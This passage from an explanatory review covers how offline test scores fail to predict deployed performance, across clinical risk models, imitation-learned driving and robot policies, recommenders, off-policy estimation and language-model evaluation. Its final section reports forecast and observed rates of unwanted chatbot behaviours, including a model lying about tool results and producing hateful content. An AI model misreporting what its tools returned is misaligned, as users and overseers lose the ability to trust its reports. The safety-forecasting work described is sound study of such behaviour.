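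averaged AUC = true AUC − α · (true AUC − 0.5) + β · σ,

with β = π / (μ₁(1 − μ₁)) and α = β(μ₁ − μ₀)(1 − μ₀ − μ₁). The average selects the wrong model if the winner's lead is smaller than β times the winner's σ minus the loser's. (The printed theorem has the models' AUCs in place of σ, but the proof has it right.) Here B leads by 0.05 and the other side is 0.12. If the winner's σ is no larger than the loser's, the selection is correct.

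Their remedy, nuisance parameter weighting, estimates in two ways how many treated patients would have had the outcome without treatment. The first fits a model of untreated risk to the control group, then counts a treated patient with an estimated risk of 40% as 0.4 of a patient with the outcome and 0.6 of one without. The second starts from the patient's actual outcome and removes the estimated effect of treatment. Of 100 isolated patients who got a call, 10 were readmitted, and the calls lowered each patient's risk by 30 percentage points, so the corrected count is 10 + 30 = 40. The method averages the AUCs from these two approaches, then combines that average with the AUC from the control group.

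They tested the method on three data sets:

- In synthetic trials of 200 people, it ranked 65 models better than the control group alone did, across a wide range of treatment effects. Its advantage shrank as the estimates of risk and treatment effect got noisier. With very noisy estimates, simple averaging was sometimes better when the treatment effect was small.
- The second test used records of 15,806 patients with urinary tract infections. Laboratories had tested each infection for resistance to two antibiotics, so the team could simulate a trial in which one drug was the treatment and the other the control, and still know both outcomes. The new method ranked 31 models better than the control group alone for samples of up to 1,000, while simple averaging ranked them worse.
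- The third was a real trial of phone calls to 1,518 discharged patients in Michigan. The hospital wanted to know whether a readmission model from the software company Epic was better than LACE, its existing index. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the standard method needed over 1,000 patients, simple averaging about 500 and the new method 200.

The antibiotic test is the most convincing because the right ranking was known and the team had to estimate the supporting models from the same small samples. In the Michigan trial, needing fewer patients does not prove accuracy, because simple averaging, which is biased, also needed fewer.

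### Monitoring a model that doctors act on

Hospitals also need to know whether a model has got worse since its release. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TREWS, which forecasts septic shock under standard care. A study found that TREWS reduced deaths by getting antibiotics to high-risk patients, but the hospital then can't see what would have happened to those patients without treatment.

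Monitoring only untreated patients distorts overall measures such as the error rate, because most of those patients are low-risk. But it can leave calibration at each forecast level undistorted. If doctors treat 75 of the 100 patients with a 40% forecast for reasons unrelated to their untreated risk, about 40% of the other 25 will still have a heart attack. Feng and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a hospital can monitor calibration without estimating anyone's chance of treatment.

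Tracking outcomes among untreated patients can also reveal a change if doctors choose sicker patients for treatment, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose only 30% of untreated patients with a 40% forecast usually have the outcome. A rise to 45% would still show that something had changed.

Their procedure adds up the differences between actual and expected outcomes from each possible starting date, and raises an alarm when the largest sum passes a limit. In simulations, it took longer to detect problems when doctors trusted the model more, because fewer high-risk patients went untreated. An alternative based on inverse-probability weights never detected the problem at the highest level of trust, even though the researchers gave it the true probabilities.

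They also used the records of 2,434 surgical patients to simulate monitoring a model that forecast nausea after surgery. Monitoring began in December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. By then the anaesthetists had changed how they gave anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, so the cause is unclear. The limits also allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

The choice of what to monitor also matters. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) simulated a readmission model whose forecasts prompted follow-up appointments. Among the methods that corrected for treatment, checking for overconfident forecasts in any subgroup was consistently best at detecting problems, ahead of tracking how often the model's high-risk and low-risk labels were correct, overall or by subgroup. Randomising the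 appointments sped up detection when the problem affected patients with an appointment, who were rare without randomisation, but slowed it when the problem affected patients without one.

### Replacing a deployed model

A hospital may not know whether its forecasts affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose in *Actions Have Consequences* to give people random forecasts and compare their outcomes. If the outcome rate is 40% after a low forecast and 20% after a high one, their formula requires about 41 people in each group. If the rates are 22% and 20%, it requires about 3,200 in each. Groups of these sizes give only about a 50% chance of detecting the effect, and an 80% chance requires roughly twice as many people. Random forecasts would also be hard to justify for seriously ill patients.

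If forecasts do affect outcomes, the hospital can try to estimate what the risk would be without the model. Boeken and colleagues treat the periods before and after deployment as two domains, and look for a set of variables, called a domain pivot, that explains the whole difference in outcomes between them. If the model affects outcomes only through treatment, the pivot might consist of the patient's features and the treatment given. Suppose records from after deployment show that high-risk patients have a 40% risk if untreated and 20% if treated, and that doctors treated a tenth of such patients before deployment. The risk before deployment was then 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20% = 38%, and the hospital can train the next model on that figure instead of the current rate. This only works if some high-risk patients still go untreated.

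Retraining also produces models that no trial has tested. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use an earlier trial to bound the average outcome under a new model. Their main assumption is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. If the new model correctly raises an alert that the old one missed, the patient should do at least as well as similar patients did in the trial. They also assume that people rely more on models that perform better, which helps when the prediction is right and hurts when it is wrong. Finally, they assume that if the new model raises no alert, the decision-maker acts as if there were no model. Trial data can contradict these assumptions but can't prove them.

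The team tested this method on data from an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail, but simulated the judges' decisions and the outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average outcome under a retrained model was 0.728, and the method bounded it between 0.616 and 0.737. An earlier method by two members of the team gave an interval three times as wide. When the new model instead raised alerts for 80% of defendants, compared with 28% in the simulated trial, the bounds widened to 0.430 and 0.761. Real judges would be a harder test because the simulated judges relied more on models that were more precise, as the method assumes, and real judges might not.

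The method also requires knowing the correct prediction for everyone in the trial, and it assumes that the forecast can't change which prediction is correct. This works for a diagnosis such as pneumonia on an X-ray, which doctors can check later, but not for the heart attack forecasts, because the drug changes whether the heart attack happens.

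## When each output shapes the next input

A driving system changes its own inputs many times a second as it steers, whereas a forecast that leads a doctor to prescribe a drug usually changes one outcome. Robots also change their own inputs, as do recommenders, whose suggestions affect what people watch and rate, which becomes data for the next suggestion. In these systems, a small error can change all later inputs, but a test on recorded inputs shows only the first error.

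### Compounding error

A policy is a predictor whose outputs are actions. Developers often train one by imitation, for example by recording an expert driver and fitting the policy to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. A held-out test then measures how often the policy picks the wrong action in situations the expert got into.

Suppose the policy picks the wrong action 1% of the time. Sooner or later it drifts towards the kerb. The expert never drove there, so the record has no example of how to get back, and the policy is likely to make another error, which takes it further from anything in the record. This is compounding error. Even if errors were independent, the chance of at least one in 100 steps would be 63%. The damage depends on whether the policy recovers:

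| Steps | Chance of at least one error | Expected errors if it recovers at once | Expected errors if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 | 37 |

The historical score is 99% in every case. In the last column, going from 10 steps to 20 roughly quadruples the number of errors.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps. Let T be the number of steps and ε the policy's error rate in the expert's situations, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Until its first error, the policy is in exactly the situations the expert would have been in, so the chance of any error in T steps is at most Tε. From then on it can lose at most 1 per step, or T in total. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

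Tε × T = T²ε.

The density-ratio bounds don't apply here because the policy can reach situations that never occurred in the record. This bound still applies because it assumes the worst about those situations. It can't be improved in general, since in some problems the loss does grow this way.

The remedy is to train the policy on the situations its own actions lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes an algorithm for this called DAgger. The developer runs the policy, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, adds those answers to the data, refits the policy and repeats.

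Let ε now be the policy's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the total extra loss is at most uTε. On a wide road u is small, because the expert can steer back within a few steps, but on a cliff edge u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than before. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a kart in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert who is available throughout training and a safe place for a half-trained policy to make mistakes.

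Imitation from recorded data alone isn't always as bad as T²ε suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) study policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. They prove that, for a given number of demonstrations, the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's grows only linearly with T if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the class of policies contains the expert, and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to task length, imitation didn't get worse as tasks got longer.

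They analyze whole runs instead of single steps, which is also a useful way to read a test score. Two policies could each have a 1% error rate over recorded runs of 100 steps, with one making all its errors in a single run out of every 100 and the other making one error in every run. The first follows the expert exactly in 99% of runs, so its average extra cost is at most 1. The second leaves the expert's path in every run, so its extra cost could be far higher. The share of recorded runs without any error distinguishes these policies, even though their average scores are the same.

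A policy that controls a robot arm or steering wheel never matches the expert's movements exactly, so counting error-free runs doesn't help. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the gap between offline and deployment error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Their result covers smooth policies that choose one action at a time with no randomness or only simple noise, and it holds even in some stable systems, where disturbances die out on their own.

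A policy that makes any deviation from the expert's path 10% larger at each step would turn a deviation of one millimetre into about 12 centimetres after 50 steps and 14 metres after 100. The expert stayed on the path, so the record contains no deviations and the policy's reaction to them doesn't affect its score. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, in some systems, the developer can't determine from the expert's data which reactions are safe.

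They also describe ways to avoid this problem. Expert data that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent it. More complex policies can also help, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time or sample actions from a diffusion model. In a simulation of a difficult case, both changes reduced the accumulated error. If the system is unstable, however, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

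### Driving scores with and without feedback

An open-loop test scores a policy's outputs on recorded inputs, while a closed-loop test lets each output affect the next input, usually in a simulator. The traditional open-loop score for driving is the distance between the policy's planned path and the path the human driver took.

Compounding error is only one reason the two kinds of test give different results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, and that other road users in open-loop tests don't react to the policy. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that these tests can't measure whether a policy recovers from its mistakes.

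Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores from both kinds of test. For the closed-loop results they used Bench2Drive, in which a policy drives 220 short routes in a simulator. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. For seven methods, the rank correlation between path error and driving score was −0.36. A useful error measure should have a correlation near −1, so this is the right direction but weak. (The figures in their table actually give −0.14.)

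They then looked at NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that checks whether a planned four-second path would be safe and make progress. Its composite score is

collisions × staying on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12,

where each term is a score and higher is better. For eight methods with results on both benchmarks, the composite had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score:

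| Method | NAVSIM composite | NAVSIM progress | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The composite puts 25 of the 28 pairs in the right order. Two of the three inversions involve SafeDrive, which is third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. SafeDrive has the best safety scores of the eight, and Wang and colleagues argue that its caution loses it points in the simulator because it drives too slowly and runs out of time.

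That explanation doesn't fit their own data very well. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt overtook SafeDrive on Bench2Drive although both score lower on safety and progress in NAVSIM, so no reweighting of those two scores could put the three in their Bench2Drive order. The version of Bench2Drive used here also has a looser time limit and reports slow driving separately from the driving score. Something that NAVSIM doesn't measure probably matters, such as how other cars react or how small delays add up over a whole route.

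With only eight methods, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. For path error, with seven methods, the interval runs from a strong useful correlation to a moderate one in the wrong direction. The methods also vary widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank. Among the five with the highest composite scores, the correlation is only 0.6. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise, because the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

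Open-loop scores may work better for comparing versions of one system. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In that study, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures fell together along a power law as Waymo scaled up a single type of model, but the relationship did not hold across different types.

### Robots: offline scores, simulators and real trials

Robotics researchers can check offline scores against physical trials, although someone has to set up and watch each trial. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first compares offline scores with success in simulation, using 27 versions of robot policies on 49 tasks. The offline score was the mean squared difference between the policy's movements and a human operator's. Its rank correlation with success was −0.61, where −1 would be ideal.

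Offline error ranked the policies perfectly when they differed only in how long they had trained. But when they differed in the amount of training data, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with larger errors tended to succeed more often. Choosing the policy with the lowest error would have lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points.

The team's explanation is that most of a recording doesn't affect success. A gripper can carry a bottle along a high or a low path, and the difference counts as a large error even though either path works, whereas a slip of a few millimetres during the grasp ruins the attempt. The team therefore had an AI agent mark the critical moments in each video and measured errors only at those moments. They also smoothed the policy's movements as the robot would and allowed for small differences in timing. The correlation improved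 to −0.87 overall and changed from +0.90 to −0.70 in the group that differed in training data.

On a real robot arm, the new score ranked policies perfectly in three of four comparisons when the same people had recorded the training and test demonstrations. With different people, it did so in only one of four, and in another it still tended to rank worse policies higher. Each comparison involved just four policies, so a perfect ranking is limited evidence. The method also can't account for valid solutions that no human demonstrated, and Huang and colleagues don't recommend it for long tasks that need planning or memory.

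In a simulator, a policy's actions can shape its next inputs without a physical robot, and recent simulators have ranked policies well. For *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to predict what a robot's cameras would show after each action. They ran eight policies inside it, starting from the first images of real trials, and had a language model score the resulting 4,186 videos. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with a leaderboard of real trials. The agreement improved as they included more trials.

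Other simulators got similar results:

- *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), by the company X Square Robot, gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores. The company had tuned its simulated arms to within millimetres of the real ones.
- *PolaRiS* (2025) found a strong correlation across six pairs of real and simulated scenes, with 20 real attempts per policy in each. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 20 attempts give a standard error of 11 points, so the real results are themselves quite noisy.
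- *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, but only from starting positions like those in the simulator's own training data.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. *DREAM* (2026) tested three policies on two tasks, both on a real robot and in a simulated copy of the scene. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower than the real robot's. A developer could use that simulator to choose a policy, but not to tell a customer how often it will succeed.

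Simulators can also rank policies in the wrong order. *Offline validation* (2026), a set of reading notes on this literature, describes a policy that scored near zero in a well-known simulator on a task it could do in reality. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even small differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to turn a better simulated score into better performance on a real robot. As with reward models, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring policies will also select for those that exploit the simulator's errors.

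### Recommenders that change their users

Recommenders' outputs also shape their later inputs, but more slowly. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. They tuned each recommender on a fixed set of ratings, then had it repeatedly make recommendations, collect the simulated users' ratings and retrain. Their offline measures were the error in predicted ratings and how well the recommender ranked items. Their online measure was the average rating of the items it recommended.

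Better offline scores went with better online ratings in all six environments, but the online gains shrank as offline scores improved. Once a recommender can pick out the items a user will like, predicting ratings more accurately doesn't change what it recommends. Two recommenders had lower prediction errors than a third but did no better online.

Feedback caused the exceptions. One very simple recommender suggested the same items to everyone, those with the highest average ratings. Offline, it ranked items about as badly as random guessing. In an environment where users grew fonder of topics they saw often, it did much better than random, because it had pushed its users towards a few topics. When the team switched off this effect, the recommender did no better than random. Another recommender started barely better than random but quickly matched the best ones after training on responses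 to its own recommendations.

These simulations were easier to predict than a real service in at least two ways. The team drew the offline ratings at random, while a real company's records come mostly from items that an earlier recommender had shown. The eleven recommenders also included one that made random predictions and one that had access to the users' true preferences, and almost any sensible score would rank those two correctly.

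Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran a test on live traffic at the online shop OTTO. They trained one model with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders, then gave each of five random groups of customers a different setting. Over two weeks in 2024, the groups saw about 26.5 million recommendations.

The main offline score was Recall@20, which measures how often the item a customer clicked next was among the model's top 20. A 1% increase in it predicted a 0.9% increase in the click-through rate, but a 0.2% decrease in the share of clicks that led to an order. The product of Recall@20 and a second score, based on how often clicks on highly ranked items had led to orders, predicted the number of items sold.

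This is better evidence than a simulation because real customers chose what to buy. But all five groups used the same model, so the experiment measured a trade-off within one system and doesn't show that Recall@20 would correctly rank two different systems.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation tries to get an online result from offline data. It estimates how well a new policy would do from the logs of an old one, by giving more weight to logged actions that the new policy would take more often. If the old policy took action a in situation x with probability π₀(a | x), the new one would take it with probability π(a | x), and the logged reward was r, then the estimate is

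V = average of [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · r.

This is importance weighting applied to actions. It works well for a single choice if the old policy chose partly at random and the company logged the probabilities. A company can't learn from its logs about actions it never took, which was also the problem for the hospital that treated everyone above a threshold.

In a sequence of choices, each action affects the next situation, so the whole sequence needs a weight. That weight is the product of the weights at each step:

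W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T.

If the average of w² at each step is 1 + χ², whatever happened before, then the average of W² over T steps is (1 + χ²)^T. The variance of W is therefore (1 + χ²)^T − 1, which grows exponentially with the number of steps.

For example, suppose a music service used to choose between a familiar song and a new one by coin toss, and the new policy would play the familiar one 60% of the time. The weights are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average of w² is only 1.04. With 1,000 logged sessions:

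| Songs per session | Average of W² | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 962 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 676 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 20 |
| 200 | 2,551 | 0.4 |

At 200 songs, a typical session has a weight of about 0.02, although the average weight is 1. Nearly all the weight comes from rare sessions that probably aren't in the log. The estimate will therefore usually be too low and occasionally far too high, even though it is correct on average.

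Language models have this problem within a single answer, because they choose one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A 200-token answer involves 200 choices, and two models' probabilities for the same answer can differ enormously. Users of commercial models often can't see these probabilities.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, study a developer who has human ratings for an old model's answers and wants to estimate the average rating of a new model's answers. One approach is to have other language models judge the new answers, then correct for the judges' mistakes:

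estimate = average judge score on new answers + weighted average of (human rating − judge score) on old answers.

With equal weights, the correction is right only if the judges make the same average error on both models' answers. Weighting by density ratios makes the estimate doubly robust, like the one for clinical models, but most of the ratios can be close to zero in a limited sample, which almost eliminates the correction.

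Xiang and colleagues instead compare answers by meaning. They convert each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then weight the old answers to be as close as possible to the new ones in Wasserstein distance. In the simplest version, each new answer's share of the weight goes to the most similar old answer. The method needs no token probabilities, but it assumes that judges make similar errors on similar answers.

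They tested the method on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, estimating how often two older OpenAI models would win. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratios without judges | 41.4 | 27.2 |
| Judges, equal weights | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Judges, density ratios | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Judges, weights by meaning (OTROPE) | 4.9 | 1.0 |

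The token probabilities were unavailable, so the team estimated the density ratios with a classifier, and the true ratios might have done better or worse. OTROPE also lost some of its advantage with a cruder embedding based on word counts, where ordinary density ratios did slightly better in one of four comparisons and equally well in another. With an error of 5 points, developers can tell a good model from a poor one, but they often compare models whose win rates differ by less than that.

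OTROPE also covers only single answers. In a longer conversation, the new model's first answer would change what the user writes next, but a replayed chat contains only the user's replies to the old model. Xiang and colleagues leave such conversations to future work.

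## Language models: tests before release and behaviour after it

Several things besides users' next messages can change between a language model's test and its use. New users bring new kinds of prompts, and test questions go out of date. Developers also put the model inside a product with its own instructions, tools and filters, and keep changing that product after release.

### Prompts from different users

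In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how much a model's performance depends on whose prompts it learned from. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million queries that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. They grouped the English prompts by date, location, and type of user (how early people joined and how much they wrote).

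They then fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts from one group and tested them on prompts from another, in 192 combinations. Each model's opponent was the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the test group. GPT-4o judged which answer was better, and most of the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Training and test prompts differ in | Model loses | Model wins |
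|---|---|---|
| Date | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% |
| Location | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate of 73% measures how often models lost comparisons, not how far any score fell, though the paper's abstract calls it a large performance drop. A model could lose 88% of its comparisons with answers that were only slightly worse. The loss rate is closer to a measure of excess risk, since it shows that a better model was available for the new prompts, but not how much better.

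The comparison by date was also milder than the other two. For example, a model trained on months 0 to 3 and tested on month 7 was compared with one trained on months 0 to 7, so much of their training data came from the same period. The comparisons on a new location or type of user had no such overlap.

Seegmiller and Preum also measured how similar the prompts were with MAUVE, a score that is near 1 for identical distributions. It averaged 0.96 for random samples of WildChat, 0.61 between types of user, 0.54 between dates and 0.05 between locations. Prompts from different types of user were slightly more alike than prompts from different dates, but the loss rate between types of user was twice as high. As with the peptides, the size of a shift in inputs doesn't determine how much it lowers performance.

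These results matter most for small, specialised models. Some of these models were trained on only 5,000 prompts, and a general chatbot trained on a much wider range might lose far less performance.

### Scores that go out of date

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions, covering subjects such as medicine, patents and court citations. They grouped each model's answers by the date of the question, then used its accuracy on one period to predict its accuracy on a later one. The error grew with the gap between the periods. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the error in predicting next month's accuracy was more than twice as large with a twelve-month-old score as with a one-month-old score.

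Two versions of GPT-5.6 were less accurate on newer questions about scientific citations but more accurate on newer ones about the news. So a developer who knows only that a benchmark is old can't tell whether its score is too high or too low.

Benchmarks usually report one average over all their questions, whatever their dates. Suppose a model's accuracy falls by two points with each later year of questions, and a benchmark covers the last five years equally. Its questions are on average three years older than next year's, so the average score will overestimate accuracy on next year's questions by six points. The score on the most recent year's questions alone will overestimate it by two points.

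However, last year's score is less precise than a five-year average because it comes from fewer questions. With 200 questions a year and an accuracy near 70%, its standard error is 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the average. If accuracy changed by only half a point a year, the average would be the better forecast.

Recent scores usually gave better predictions than the average of all earlier scores. Thomas and colleagues found that using only the latest year's score instead of that average cut the error by about a third. Using only the latest month's score cut it by about a fifth, and by 45% on LiveCodeBench. Forecasting methods that follow the trend reduced the error further on monthly data.

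Better forecasts of accuracy didn't always lead to better model choices. With yearly data, methods that took account of dates roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best available model. With monthly data, using the latest score made forecasts more accurate but didn't improve the choice. Much of the error it removed affected all the models equally, as when a month's questions were unusually hard, so removing it didn't change their ranking.

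### API scores and chatbot scores

Researchers usually test commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts directly. Most people use a chatbot website or app, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and other software.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface between March and May 2026. They used nine benchmarks and asked each question five times, each time in a new chat with personalisation switched off. They sent each question to the API and the chatbot within seconds of each other, in case the company updated the model in between.

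Accuracy was 3.4 points higher through the API on average, with a standard error of 1.1. The gap for individual systems ranged from 1.9 to 4.6 points. Repeated answers to the same question also agreed more often through the API (96.9% versus 94.8%).

The gap between API and chatbot scores varied enough across systems and benchmarks to change how the systems ranked. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in the chatbot (90.8% against 93.9%). Across the nine benchmarks, the average rank correlation between API and chatbot scores was 0.52. It was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on one where all scores were between about 92% and 96%. As with the accuracy lines for image classifiers, scores can distinguish good models from bad ones even when they can't rank models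 that are nearly equal.

The questions were identical, so a company that monitored only its users' prompts would see no shift. The whole gap comes from the change in expected loss at a given input, which is the second part of the earlier split.

The team tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. When they added hidden instructions that people had published for five of the systems, repeated answers became about as inconsistent as the chatbots', but the average absolute accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing how randomly the models chose words, or how long they reasoned, didn't reliably help either.

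We don't know how much of the gap comes from the software around the model. Companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in a chatbot, so in some cases Wang and colleagues may have compared two different models. A buyer who relies on an API score to choose a chatbot also can't be sure that the chatbot runs the model that was tested.

### Instructions that help one task and hurt another

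Developers of applications can also change a model's behaviour by rewriting its instructions. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested several general-purpose additions on two small models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. In the extraction task, the model had to return data in a strict format with no other text. In the retrieval task, it had to answer from a supplied passage and cite it. The third task tested whether it followed instructions such as a word limit. The numbers of cases passed were:

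| Model and task | Basic prompt | General rules added | Full "improved" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama 3, retrieval | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, retrieval | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The general rules greatly improved Qwen's extraction but cut its retrieval passes from 26 to 9, so a developer who tested only extraction might add them everywhere and make retrieval worse. The same rules slightly improved Llama's retrieval, so a test on one model didn't predict the effect on the other.

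Commey also tried guidance written not to conflict with the tasks, but it still lowered the retrieval results, to 16 for Llama and 21 for Qwen.

The largest drop is too big to be due to chance, but many of the smaller differences could be. Commey generated 40 of the 90 cases from templates, and the retrieval task checked for citation marks and expected words rather than whether the passage supported the answer. Larger models may also be less sensitive to such rules.

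### How often a component acts

Many changes affect only some tasks. Coding models work inside a harness, the software that gives them tools, shows them the results and determines when they have finished. A developer might add a component to the harness that reminds the model to reread the requirements only after the model's code has passed the model's own tests.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, derive a limit on what such a component can do. Imagine running each task twice, with and without the component, using the same random numbers. Let Y₁ be 1 if the run with the component succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Y₀ be the same for the run without it. Until the component first acts, the two runs are identical. If it never acts, they have the same outcome, so

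|Y₁ − Y₀| ≤ 1 if the component acts, and Y₁ − Y₀ = 0 if it doesn't.

Let a be the exposure, meaning the share of tasks on which the component acts. Averaging over all tasks gives

|E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]| ≤ a.

The component changes the average success rate by a·v, where a is its exposure (the share of tasks on which it acts) and v is the average change in success rate on those tasks. Because v lies between −1 and 1, the component can raise or lower the average success rate by at most a.

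A component that acts on 2% of a benchmark's tasks can change the benchmark score by at most two points. If it acts on 40% of the tasks in use, it could change the success rate in use by up to 40 points. Suppose it raises the benchmark score by one point, which means it raises the success rate on the tasks it acts on by 50 points. The same effect in use would raise the overall success rate by 20 points. But the tasks in use may be different. If the component lowered the success rate on the tasks it acts on there by 25 points, the overall rate would fall by 10 points.

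The difference between the two changes splits in much the same way as the change in risk:

Δ_Q − Δ_P = (a_Q − a_P)·v_P + a_Q·(v_Q − v_P),

where Δ is the change in success rate, and P and Q stand for the benchmark and the deployed tasks. In the example, the extra exposure would add 19 points and the lower value per exposed task would take away 30. The total is −11, the difference between a loss of 10 points in use and a gain of one on the benchmark.

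Even if v doesn't change, a benchmark with low exposure can't measure it precisely. The component acts on about 20 of the 1,000 benchmark tasks, so the standard error of v can be as high as 0.22. If exposure in use is 40%, the forecast success rate has a standard error of up to nine percentage points.

The developer can often estimate before release the share of tasks on which the component will act, by running its trigger on logs from the old system. This works because the old and new versions behave identically until the component first acts. If it would have acted on 3% of logged tasks, and future tasks are similar, it can change the success rate by at most about three percentage points. Causing a timeout by slowing the system also counts as acting.

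The bound does not limit how far a score can fall when a component acts on every task, as new general instructions do. Qwen's retrieval pass rate could fall by 57 points because Commey's rules were in every prompt.

How much a component can help also depends on the original success rate p. If it fixes a share r of the failures and breaks a share q of the successes, the change is

(1 − p)·r − p·q.

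Xia and colleagues tested several methods that automatically rewrite a harness, using a model that solved 73.2% of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. With that starting score, a rewrite improves the result only if it fixes failures at more than 2.7 times the rate at which it breaks successes. One existing method, Meta-Harness, gained 2.0 points on the tasks used to develop the rewrite but lost 4.1 points on DeepSWE. On DeepSWE, it fixed about 47% of the failures and broke about 23% of the successes, a ratio of about 2.

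Their own method adds advice only in particular situations and raised the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points, to 76.4%. Giving the same advice at the first opportunity instead lowered the score to 72.6%, mainly because it turned more successes into failures. This fits the idea that a component should act only where it is useful. However, the evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the 3.2-point gain runs from −2.4 to 8.8.

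### Replaying recorded conversations

A company with a popular chatbot can avoid some of these problems by testing a new model on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Sample messages at random from users' recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
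2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of unwanted behaviour.
4. Use another model to count how often each known kind occurs, and treat that rate as the forecast.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real conversations.

For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, such as producing hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. They registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation. On 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, they registered new forecasts, which the main results are based on.

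Some of the rates, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
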